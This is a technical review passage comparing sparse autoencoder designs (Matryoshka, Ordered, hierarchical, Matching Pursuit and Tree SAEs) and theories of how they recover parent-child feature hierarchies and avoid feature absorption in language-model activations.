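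On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five prefixes and set each prefix's loss weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of 1 gives the ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and a multiple of 0 gives a flat SAE. Multiples around 0.75, which give the smallest prefix a weight of about 0.32, did best on sparse probing, feature splitting and one of the two concept-removal tests, and still led to little absorption. Larger multiples did better on the other removal test, which should measure the same ability, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also show that one weight per prefix cannot always balance every parent-child pair, as one would expect because the tilt depends on the child's frequency.

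### What the prefix sizes decide

In this loss, a feature counts as general if it greatly lowers the error when only a few latents are available. That depends on how often and how strongly the feature occurs, not on whether it has children. A common punctuation mark can therefore get an earlier latent than a broad but rare concept such as Basque grammar. If the latents for Basque grammar and Basque verbs both come late, they may fall into the same group of new latents, and the loss then does not keep the verb latent from absorbing the broader one. In Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the last group held 34,816 of the 65,536 latents.

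Most active latents come from the start of the list. In another of their SAEs, with 36,864 latents, 22 of the 32 latents active on an average input were among the first 2,304.

Bussmann and colleagues tested how much the sizes matter by training variants with three, five and ten prefixes. Three prefixes gave better next-word prediction than five but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption but much worse prediction and less interpretable latents. Drawing the sizes at random for each batch changed little. When each loss was weighted in proportion to the number of latents it added, prediction matched that of flat SAEs but absorption increased. Using five equally weighted losses is thus a compromise between several scores that the user chooses, and other sizes would divide the same network's features into general and specific differently.

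### One prefix for every latent

Ordered SAEs avoid having to choose dictionary sizes by training every prefix of the latents as a dictionary. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) assign a probability p(ℓ) to the prefix ending at latent ℓ and minimise the average error over all prefixes, weighted by p(ℓ). The idea comes from nested dropout (Rippel and colleagues, 2014). In a linear autoencoder with perpendicular atoms, and no more atoms than dimensions, nested dropout recovers the principal components in order of variance, whereas an ordinary loss determines only the subspace they span.

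Wang and colleagues claim a similar result for sparse dictionaries. They assume that the data are exact combinations of at most m atoms with non-negative weights, that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition (every linear dependence involves more than 2m atoms), and that the atoms are numbered from most to least frequent. Their theorem is that, under these assumptions, every global minimum of the nested loss recovers the true atoms in that order.

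The running example meets these conditions but contradicts the conclusion. The atoms a and b are linearly independent, and dog is more frequent than labrador. However, as the table above shows, for any positive weights on the two prefixes, some tilt of the dog atom lowers the nested loss. The proof relies on the spark condition to make the dictionary unique, but the flat theorems also need varied supports, which a hierarchy does not provide. The proof also assumes that any remaining error overlaps with inputs on which the last latent is active. In the tilted solution, the full dictionary's error lies entirely on dogs that are not labradors, where the last latent is off.

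In experiments, strict nesting improved agreement between runs in some respects. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five atoms active per input and some atoms active much more often than others. The table gives the average cosine similarity between atoms matched one to one, and the rank correlation between the learned order and the true order.

| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to true atoms | Agreement with true order |
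|---|---|---|---|
| Flat top-k | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

No feature implied another in these data. Training also froze the Ordered SAEs' latents one at a time, from first to last, which Wang and colleagues did not do on language models. In a smaller test with 32 atoms and almost equal frequencies, Ordered, flat top-k and Matryoshka SAEs all reached a similarity of about 0.9 to the true atoms, and the Ordered SAEs were better only at recovering the atoms' order.

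On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine random seeds, the order of the latents in two Ordered SAEs had a rank correlation of nearly 0.8, higher than for either Matryoshka version. But the atoms agreed less on average than those of the Matryoshka SAEs. Agreement was high for the first part of the list, then fell below that of the random-size Matryoshka SAEs somewhere between latent 1,024 and latent 2,048. On Pythia 70M, it fell below at around latent 128.

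When two Ordered SAEs started from the same random weights but trained on different text, the order of their atoms agreed almost perfectly, and the atoms had an average similarity of 0.8. Much of this agreement may come from the shared start, because the later latents hardly moved during training. Wang and colleagues also warn that a wrong order can suppress equally valid dictionaries, and that covering all prefixes takes more computation.

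### Reusing the first prefix

Agreement between runs can also come from passing latents from one run to the next. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) trains a Matryoshka SAE, ranks the latents in its smallest reconstruction by their estimated effect on next-word prediction, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect. The estimate is the latent's activation times the gradient of the prediction loss along its atom. The encoder directions of the selected latents become the frozen core of the next SAE, and all other weights are randomly reinitialized.

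After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the cores of the last two rounds shared 197 latents. Martin-Linares and Ling also trained a control SAE with a random frozen core of the same size. Training drove the random core's activity towards zero, whereas the selected core stayed in use, so the selected directions are useful to a newly trained SAE. Each round received these directions from the one before, so later rounds did not rediscover them independently. Few latents carried over between rounds at most other sparsity levels.

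New SAEs built on the 197 latents had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and improved several other scores, although their latents were much harder to interpret at the lowest L0. Only the encoder directions are shared, so a latent's threshold and atom can still differ between SAEs. In the running example, freezing the encoder row for dog would fix the ratio between the latent's responses to labradors and to other dogs at whatever value the first SAE learned.

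## Autoencoders that gate children by parents or extract features in sequence

Matryoshka training changes the loss but leaves the encoder flat, so latents activate independently of one another except when they compete for the k places. Three other designs have encoders in which some latents' activations depend on others'. In the hierarchical SAE and Tree SAE, a child latent can fire only if its parent does. Matching Pursuit SAE activates latents one at a time, and each new latent explains the part of the input that the previous ones left unexplained. The hierarchical SAE and Matching Pursuit SAE both draw on a result about the geometry of concepts in language models.

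### Right angles between general and specific concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation vector ℓ into probabilities for the next token. Each token y has a vector g(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)). A concept such as "animal" corresponds to a set of tokens, the words for animals. A vector represents the concept if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, including the relative odds of different animals.

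This requirement constrains the angles between vectors. Adding the animal vector to ℓ multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by the exponential of its inner product with g(dog) − g(eagle). The odds stay the same only if that inner product is zero, so every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal vector. Park and colleagues use this common value to set the vector's length, and prove that a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part. In the dog and labrador example, the labrador vector would be a + b with b perpendicular to a, which is conditional orthogonality. The theorem assumes that such exact vectors exist, and Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce them.

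They tested the theory on Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3 8B, using the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet that have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. WordNet is a database that links English words to the broader categories they belong to. For each category, they estimated a vector from some of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, Gemma's held-out nouns scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors. The estimated vectors for parents and children also approximately formed the predicted right angles.

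The projections are good evidence that the token vectors encode category membership, but the angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, reports the same right angles for made-up categories of unrelated words, and even for random token vectors from an untrained model. It traces them to a step called whitening, in which Park and colleagues rescale the token vectors to have equal variance in every direction. Whitening makes the token vectors nearly perpendicular, and the theorem then holds for any categories. If the token vectors are exactly perpendicular with length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its m members, then the squared length of this average is 1/m. Its inner product with the average of any subset of the members is also 1/m, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the larger category's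 vector, whatever the words mean. Gemma's 256,000 token vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but random directions in that space have typical cosines of only about 0.02.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer another explanation. They found that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, and that the strength of this association falls, on average, roughly exponentially with distance. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, these strengths approximately determine the inner products between the vectors. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted curve falls to 0.29 of its value with each step in the tree. If the animal vector is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", this curve gives a cosine of −0.04 between the animal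 vector and the bird vector minus the animal vector. The two are nearly perpendicular, although the model does not require the animal direction to leave the odds between birds and fish unchanged. Gemma's token vectors show the same overall pattern as word2vec, in which the main directions of variation separate animals from plants first and finer groups later.

The theorem also covers only the final layer and the vocabulary, while SAEs usually work on the layers in between. Its right angles hold only after whitening, which changes angles, and SAEs use the ordinary inner product. For example, if a and b are perpendicular unit vectors after whitening, and undoing the whitening stretches vectors twice as much along a + b as along a − b, then the cosine between the two original directions is 0.6.

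### A small autoencoder behind each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, turned Park and colleagues' picture into the hierarchical SAE. In this picture, "dog" has a direction of its own, and the breeds are points in a low-dimensional subspace that belongs to "dog". The autoencoder therefore has a top level of ordinary latents, each with a private autoencoder for its children. It processes an activation vector x as follows:

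1. The top-level encoder computes its code and keeps the 32 largest activations.
2. For each active top-level latent, a learned matrix maps x to a short list of 4 or 8 numbers.
3. That latent's private autoencoder, which has 16 or 64 sublatents, encodes this list and keeps only the strongest sublatent.
4. A second learned matrix maps the private autoencoder's output back to the full space.
5. The reconstruction is the sum of the active top-level atoms, times their weights, and all the outputs from step 4.

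Keeping only one sublatent per parent makes siblings mutually exclusive. It also seems to require a breed sublatent whenever the dog latent is active, but that sublatent can activate weakly. In a test on Gemma's token vectors, Muchane and colleagues found that most words activated sublatents only weakly.

The private autoencoders add little computation because only 32 of them run on each input. With 16,384 top-level latents and the 2,304 entries of a Gemma 2 2B activation vector, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications. For each of the 32 active latents, mapping the activation vector down to 4 numbers and back up takes 2 × 4 × 2,304 multiplications, or about 0.6 million in total. The private autoencoders themselves need about 4,000. The hierarchy therefore adds less than 2% to the computation and gives 278,528 latents in total. A flat SAE with that many latents would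 need about 17 times as much computation.

Gating alone does not determine the shift t. The matrices in steps 2 and 4 are called projections, but their output need not be perpendicular to the parent's atom, so the labrador sublatent can carry any share of the dog direction. The loss narrows the choice of t by adding 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, which is a Matryoshka loss with a small weight on the first prefix. If the dog atom stays at a, the error is lowest at t = 0, and the L1 penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, is too weak to move this minimum much. If the dog atom can move and a fifth of dogs are labradors, the calculation for Matryoshka training gives it a tilt of about 1.3 degrees towards the labrador direction. Another term in the loss pushes each top-level encoder row to be perpendicular to the other top-level atoms. This keeps top-level latents from duplicating one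 another but does not act between a parent and its sublatents.

Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a flat top-k SAE at every dictionary size they tried. With 64 sublatents per parent, it matched a flat SAE that needed four times the computation. But the comparison favours the hierarchical SAE, because it can use 32 sublatents in addition to its 32 top-level latents, while the flat SAE has 32 active latents in total.

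On the first-letter test, absorption was lower than in the flat SAE and rose more slowly with dictionary size. To check whether the same latents fire on a passage in different languages, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the flat one. The other five language pairs also shared more in the hierarchical SAE.

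The evidence that the sublatents form a real hierarchy consists of examples. One top-level latent responded to marriage, including the Serbian and Hindi words for it, and had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another represented the Bay Area and had a sublatent for Stanford, which is a part of the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area. Muchane and colleagues also found latents that were hard to interpret.

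### Taking out one latent at a time

In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if atoms on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, whatever the angles within a level. This is stronger than the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' theorem because each child must also be perpendicular to parents other than its own. It cannot hold in a large dictionary whose first level spans the whole space, because no direction is then perpendicular to every parent, though each child can still be perpendicular to its own parent.

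Their Matching Pursuit SAE encourages such right angles through its encoder, which repeats a greedy procedure from the 1990s. It starts with the residual r = x − b, where b is the learned offset, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of r with every atom and pick the atom d with the largest one.
2. Add this inner product, d·r, to the weight of d in the code.
3. Subtract (d·r)d from r.

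The encoder uses the dictionary itself, so it needs no weights of its own. After each round, the new residual is perpendicular to the atom just picked, since d·(r − (d·r)d) = d·r − d·r = 0 when d has length 1. The squared length of the residual also falls by (d·r)² in each round, so further rounds never increase the error. The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recent atom, because a later subtraction can bring back a component along an earlier one. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that takes more computation, prevents this by refitting the coefficients of all the selected atoms in each round. Costa and colleagues found that their residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier atoms without this refitting.

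The procedure restricts which dictionaries can fit the dog and labrador data exactly in two rounds. On a labrador input, the first round leaves a residual perpendicular to the first atom. The second round can remove this residual completely only if the second atom points along it, so the two atoms must be perpendicular, which means t = 0. The only exception is t = −1, where the child atom points along a + b and reconstructs the input in one round. The table gives the result for atoms of length 1.

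| Shift t | Atom picked first on a labrador | Rounds used | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dog | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0 | either (a tie) | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | labrador | 2 | 0.04 |
| −0.9 | labrador | 2 | 0.002 |
| −1 | labrador | 1 | 0 |

All these versions fit equally well in an ordinary SAE, while the sequential encoder reduces the continuous range to two values of t. But the barrier between the two is low, at most about 0.043 in squared error, and t = −1 needs one fewer round. The greedy rule also favours the specific atom, because a labrador input has a larger inner product with the labrador atom than with the dog atom for any t below zero.

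Costa and colleagues tested the Matching Pursuit SAE on artificial data with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Parents were perpendicular to children, and the angles among siblings varied. A ReLU SAE and a batch top-k SAE absorbed the parents into the children. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave the siblings negative cosines absent from the true directions, the kind of distortion that feature hedging would produce. The Matching Pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling angles when the siblings were slightly or moderately similar. Errors in both grew as the siblings became more similar, and when similarity was highest, it kept parents perpendicular to children at the expense of the sibling angles. The data were conditionally orthogonal by design, so the test does not show what happens when a child's direction is not perpendicular to its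 parent's.

On four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer), Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Adding rounds after training always improved its reconstruction, while top-k SAEs could get worse when k differed from its training value. Its dictionary atoms were more similar to one another overall than those of other SAEs, but the atoms picked for any single input were less similar. One would expect this if the dictionary held several overlapping versions of related concepts and the encoder picked compatible ones.

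Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLIP's vectors for photographs and their captions. Most latents in the ordinary SAEs responded to only photographs or only captions, but many in the Matching Pursuit SAE responded to both. The researchers suspect that its early rounds remove whatever is specific to images or to text, leaving the shared part for later rounds.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion study by the same group, suggests that the rounds do not follow the order of a hierarchy. The group trained a dictionary of 1,000 atoms on handwritten digits, with ten rounds per image. Early rounds tended to pick atoms that looked like whole digits, and later rounds added pen strokes, which the group describes as moving from coarse to fine. But the atoms with the largest weights were also used somewhat less often, whereas a parent must be active at least as often as any of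 its children. The early atoms are more like the absorbed labrador atom a + b, which explains most of a rare kind of input at once, than like a general "dog" atom.

### A parent for every latent

*Tree SAE* applies gating at several levels. It divides the latents into two or four levels and assigns each latent a parent at a lower-numbered level, or an imaginary root that is always on. If f_i is the ordinary activation of latent i and p is its parent, the gated activation is

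f_i* = f_i if f_p* > 0, and f_i* = 0 otherwise.

The rule applies at every level, so an inactive dog latent also switches off any latents below the labrador latent. As in Matryoshka training, the loss sums the reconstruction errors from using the first level alone, the first two levels together, and so on.

A fixed tree wastes latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets almost no training signal. Tree SAE therefore reassigns dead children, those that have not fired for 10 million tokens. Candidate parents must fire at least once every 50,000 tokens, and each is scored by the total training loss on the inputs where it was active. Tree SAE then assigns the children one at a time, each to the parent with the highest score per child, counting the new one. Suppose that two parents have scores of 12 and 5 and there are four children to place. The first two children go to the first parent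 (12 against 5, then 12/2 = 6 against 5), the third goes to the second parent (5 against 12/3 = 4), and the fourth goes to the first (4 against 5/2 = 2.5). This split of three and one makes the lowest score per child as high as possible, at 4, compared with 2.5 for an even split. Halfway through training, any children that are still dead move to the root, where no parent can switch them off.

The reassignment uses only loss and activity, so meaning does not directly affect which parent a child is first assigned to. A child that fires keeps its parent. The tree therefore partly reflects which assignments lasted through training, and a different random initialization might produce a different tree.

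A latent can also avoid the gate by being assigned to the root. A labrador latent assigned to the dog latent can be on only when the dog latent is on, but one assigned to the root can be on regardless. If its atom is a + b, it can represent labradors by itself, as in the absorbed dictionary. The loss at each level discourages this only if the labrador latent is on a later level than the dog latent.

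The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 24,576 latents, with 32, 48, 64 or 80 active latents per input. Every SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The number of active latents at each level of Tree SAE matched the average for the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE. The results, averaged over sparsity levels, were as follows:

- On feature absorption and splitting, Tree SAE was close to Matryoshka, and both did much better than top-k. Matching Pursuit SAE did worse than top-k on both.
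- On composition, Tree SAE was slightly worse than Matryoshka and clearly better than top-k.
- Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed the activation vectors best. Tree SAE came next, well ahead of both Matryoshka and top-k.
- Automatic descriptions of the latents predicted their activity about equally well for Tree SAE and Matryoshka, and less well for Matching Pursuit SAE.

Matching Pursuit SAE's poor absorption score is consistent with the calculation above, in which the greedy encoder picks the specific atom first and then gains little or nothing by adding the parent. The test did not examine the order in which the encoder picked atoms, so it does not prove this explanation. The method's success on artificial data did not carry over to this language model.

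At a dictionary size of about 6,000, Tree SAE did better than Matryoshka on absorption, splitting and composition. At about 49,000, the two were roughly equal, so gating may help most when latents are scarce.

*Tree SAE* reports that children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, and interprets this as evidence that they represent different aspects of the parent. But siblings with unrelated meanings would also rarely be active together, because few children are active at all. With two levels and 32 active latents, an average input activates 26 latents on the first level and only 6 on the second, so at least 20 of the 26 have no active child.

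Dead latents remain a weakness. In one run with four levels and 32 active latents, reassignment brought the share of dead latents almost to zero at every level, while without it 8% of the third level stayed dead. But that run also used an auxiliary loss at every level, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. The main experiments used this loss only at the first level, because that improved reconstruction, and the resulting SAEs had many more dead latents than other types. *Tree SAE* suggests a softer gate as a remedy, which would let a child fire weakly without its parent, much as the hidden Markov tree does with a small probability P_L.

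### What gating and right angles do to the shift

For a parent and child in the right positions, the gate acts as a hierarchy constraint and excludes only t = −1. The additional loss on the parent's level then selects the t that makes the child atom perpendicular to the parent atom, as in Matryoshka training. Matching pursuit favours the same t, apart from the absorbed version.

This value is right only if the labrador direction is perpendicular to the dog direction. Suppose instead that the network represents labradors by adding a direction c of length 1 whose cosine with a is 0.6. Then c = 0.6a + 0.8b, and a labrador input is a + c = 1.6a + 0.8b. The versions of the dictionary now have the child atom c − ta and the parent weight 1 + t, and the true version still has t = 0. But the child atom is perpendicular to a only if a·c − t = 0, which gives t = 0.6. In general, requiring a right angle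 sets t to the cosine between the two true directions.

| Rule | t if the cosine is 0 | t if the cosine is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Child on only if its parent is on | any above −1 | any above −1 |
| Child atom perpendicular to parent atom | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gate and a loss at each level, dog atom held at a | 0 | 0.6 |
| Exact fit in two rounds of matching pursuit | 0 or −1 | 0.6 or −1 |

At t = 0.6, the child atom points along b with weight 0.8, and the dog latent has weight 1.6 on labradors and 1 on other dogs. Someone reading the code would conclude that the network represents "dog" more strongly on labradors, although in this example it represents "dog" equally on all dogs. Setting the labrador latent to zero would also leave 1.6a, whereas removing c leaves a. If the cosine were −0.6, the same rule would give a dog weight of 0.4 on labradors, which looks just like partial absorption.

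Matching pursuit would fail even with the true atoms a and c. On a labrador, both have an inner product of 1.6 with the input. If matching pursuit picks a first, it gives a weight of 1.6 to a and 0.64 to c, but the true weights are both 1. It then stops making progress because neither atom has a positive inner product with the residual, which leaves about 7% of the input's squared length unexplained. Training would therefore replace c with b.

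We cannot tell from trained autoencoders whether the cosine between the network's parent and child directions is 0 or 0.6. *Tree SAE* measured the cosine between parent and child atoms for pairs in which the parent was always active when the child was. Its average absolute value was 0.044 in Tree SAE and 0.060 in a top-k SAE, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. However, every plane that contains the parent's direction also contains a direction perpendicular to it, so training with a loss that favours right angles can always find one, whatever directions the network uses.

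## Reading a hierarchy off a flat dictionary

An ordinary autoencoder has no built-in tree, but one can look for parents and children among its latents after training. The usual criterion is activation coverage, the share of a child latent's active inputs on which a candidate parent latent is also active:

coverage = (inputs with both latents active) / (inputs with the child latent active).

Two latents count as parent and child if the parent's coverage of the child, the fraction of the child's inputs on which the parent also fires, exceeds a chosen threshold. Coverage depends on the order of the pair. If 25% of inputs contain dogs and 5% contain labradors, the dog latent covers all of the labrador latent's inputs, but the labrador latent covers only 20% of the dog latent's.

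Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues used in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), takes activation strengths into account. It is the cosine between the activations of the two latents on the inputs where the child is active. *Tree SAE* compared four versions and found that the best one replaces every activation with 0 or 1. If the child is active on n inputs and the parent on s of them, this version gives s/√(ns) = √(s/n), which is the square root of the activation coverage and so ranks pairs in the same order.

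In the running example, both measures equal 1 for every shift t above −1 and 0 at t = −1. They therefore cannot distinguish between values of t above −1, and they do not detect a pair at all once the child has absorbed the parent.

### Decomposing the atoms

When a parent is absorbed, its direction remains in the atoms of its children. If every breed has an atom of the form (a + b_i)/√2, all these atoms share the direction a, which accounts for half of their squared length. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such shared parts with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder that trains on the decoder directions of the first and writes each atom as a sparse sum of meta-atoms. At t = 0 the dog and breed atoms are perpendicular, so a meta-SAE finds nothing in common. Coverage and meta-SAEs therefore complement each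 other, since coverage finds a pair as long as t is above −1, and a meta-SAE finds the shared direction when t is well below 0.

However, a shared direction need not be a parent. In a GPT-2 autoencoder, the atom of a latent for Einstein split into meta-atoms for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Einstein belongs to the category "scientist", but "Germany" is only something associated with him. Meta-atoms can also come from independent features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. A sparsity penalty favours the nine when the dictionary has room for them, and a meta-SAE would split the "blue square" atom into "blue" and "square", neither of which implies the other.

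Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes with a method they call stitching. Because an SAE's output is a sum of one contribution per latent, they could add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacks, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represents that information and the combined output includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

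They applied this to eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing all combinations of latents would take too long, so they classified a larger SAE's latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every atom of the smaller SAE was below a threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, latents below the threshold tended to lower the reconstruction error and latents above it tended to raise it.

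They then turned the 768-latent SAE into the one with 12,288 latents, passing through each size in between. At each size they first added the novel latents, which raised the L0, and then swapped groups of similar latents, which lowered it on average. Both steps reduced the error on average. Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as the "blue square" latent would.

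Leask and colleagues conclude from these results that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They therefore expect that training larger SAEs will not produce a single correct set of units, and they advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, because adding the missing latents reduces the reconstruction error. The evidence against atomicity is weaker. If a network represents labradors by a single direction c that has a cosine of 0.6 with the dog direction, a meta-SAE can still split c into a dog part and a remainder. A meta-SAE shows that atoms share parts, but not whether those parts come from the network or from the sparsity penalty.

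### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue the opposite. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a non-negative weighted sum of at most K of M true atoms, and that the dictionary preserves at least a fixed fraction γ of the length of any vector with up to 2K non-zero entries. The second assumption is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, and it guarantees that each input has only one K-sparse code.

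Their first theorem concerns alternative dictionaries that satisfy the same length condition and also reproduce every input exactly. No alternative can use fewer than K active atoms. One with M atoms and K active ones must be the true dictionary, up to order. One with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K active atoms on some input. This last result is the main addition, because the older uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. For almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs far more than 2K active atoms on some input. In 3,072 dimensions, one with 10% fewer atoms would need at least 309 active atoms on some input.

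The proof starts from the same fact as the older theorems, that the span of any K true atoms lies inside the span of some K′ rival atoms, where K′ is the rival dictionary's sparsity. Each true atom is therefore a combination of a few rival atoms. Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the rival atoms in its combination. They show that if K′ is below 2K, they can match every true atom to a different one of its linked rival atoms, so the rival dictionary has at least M atoms.

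The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together, with weights varied enough to span all K dimensions. A hierarchy breaks this premise, as it does with the older theorems, and the dictionaries with nonzero shifts are alternatives of the same size and sparsity.

The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m atoms whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i, both its direction and its activations, whenever

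p_i ≥ C × T(m),

where C depends on neither m nor M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more of the common atoms and keeps the ones it already had.

The intuition behind the theorem is that someone who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". A lone tree would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", and the two invented words would do no better than "tree" and "sidewalk". The theorem therefore assumes that each atom sometimes occurs without each other atom. It also assumes that the dictionary uses exactly the true K. Even then, if the frequencies fall off as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only like √m. In simulations, trained SAEs recovered far more.

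The third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies in which each family has one parent and two children, and an active family has its parent and exactly one child active. For every sufficiently common family, a near-optimal dictionary has one latent that is active almost exactly when the parent is, and one such latent for each child. As in an earlier example where the parent's direction could not be determined, the parent never occurs alone. But here the strengths of parent and child vary freely, so dog and labrador together span a plane, dog and poodle span another, and the two planes intersect in the line through the dog direction a.

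The free strengths also rule out absorption. The shift t cannot go below minus the smallest ratio of parent to child strength, which can be arbitrarily close to zero here, so exact reconstruction requires t ≥ 0. Every t ≥ 0 fits with the same latents active on the same inputs, so the theorem guarantees the children's activation patterns but not their directions. If the dog strength never fell below the labrador strength, t = −1 would fit exactly and the theorem would not apply. Whether large flat dictionaries avoid absorption therefore depends on how strongly real networks represent general features relative to specific ones.

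### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors. They set k to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for larger ones, and 128 for the two largest.

An atom counted as persistent if one-to-one matching with every larger dictionary paired it with an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common atoms were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for Gemini, with two controls.

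| Latents | Persistent atoms | Persistent atoms with k = 128 | Atoms with a match in a second run of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

At 32,768 latents, an atom was almost as likely to persist in all larger dictionaries as to reappear in a second run of the same size. Much of the loss of atoms at that width therefore comes from ordinary instability between random seeds, not from the increase in size.

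The test of hierarchies used categories with known parents: the first one and two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, the latent and activation threshold that detected it best on half of the data were scored by F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

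For some parents, detection got worse and then recovered. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on words that begin with each of four longer prefixes.

| Latents | k | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row shows absorption. At that size the dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their atoms contained part of the "a" direction. For instance, the "ab" atom was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom.

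According to Peng and colleagues, the outcome depends on how many latents a family gets. One latent covers the whole family, two each combine one child with the parent's direction, and three can represent the parent and both children separately. But the dip disappeared when they trained the smaller dictionaries with k = 128. The parent had gone missing because k was too small, and its return in the largest dictionaries may be due as much to the higher k as to the additional latents. The paper's example of a pet with two kinds also shows that size alone is not enough. When all strengths equal 1, the atoms pet + cat and pet + dog reconstruct every input exactly with one active latent per input, so a third latent would not lower the error.

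The directions of related latents were also closer to perpendicular in the larger dictionary. Among the latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity between atoms was 0.144 at 32,768 latents and 0.008 at 131,072. If the siblings' own directions are perpendicular, two atoms b₁ − ta and b₂ − ta have a cosine of t²/(1 + t²), so these medians correspond to shifts of about 0.41 and 0.09. The third theorem does not predict a shift near zero, because under it every t ≥ 0 is equally good. Since k also doubled between the two dictionaries, this comparison does not isolate the effect of width either.

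Leask and colleagues' findings partly fit this theory. The recovery principle predicts the novel latents they found in larger dictionaries, and it predicts combined latents when k is too small. In their series, the larger SAEs used fewer active latents for the same information, whereas Peng and colleagues let k rise with width. The two groups disagree about whether a large dictionary with enough active latents would still combine features. Peng and colleagues think it would not, and suggest that scaling up ordinary SAEs reduces the need to build in a hierarchy.

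Their evidence has three main limits. First, they tested vectors that summarise whole texts, and name the activation vectors inside language models as the next step. Second, nobody knows the true K, and they chose k by hand for each width. Third, when they analysed the smaller dictionaries, they used the atoms of the largest as a stand-in for the true ones, so this analysis cannot reveal errors in the largest dictionary.

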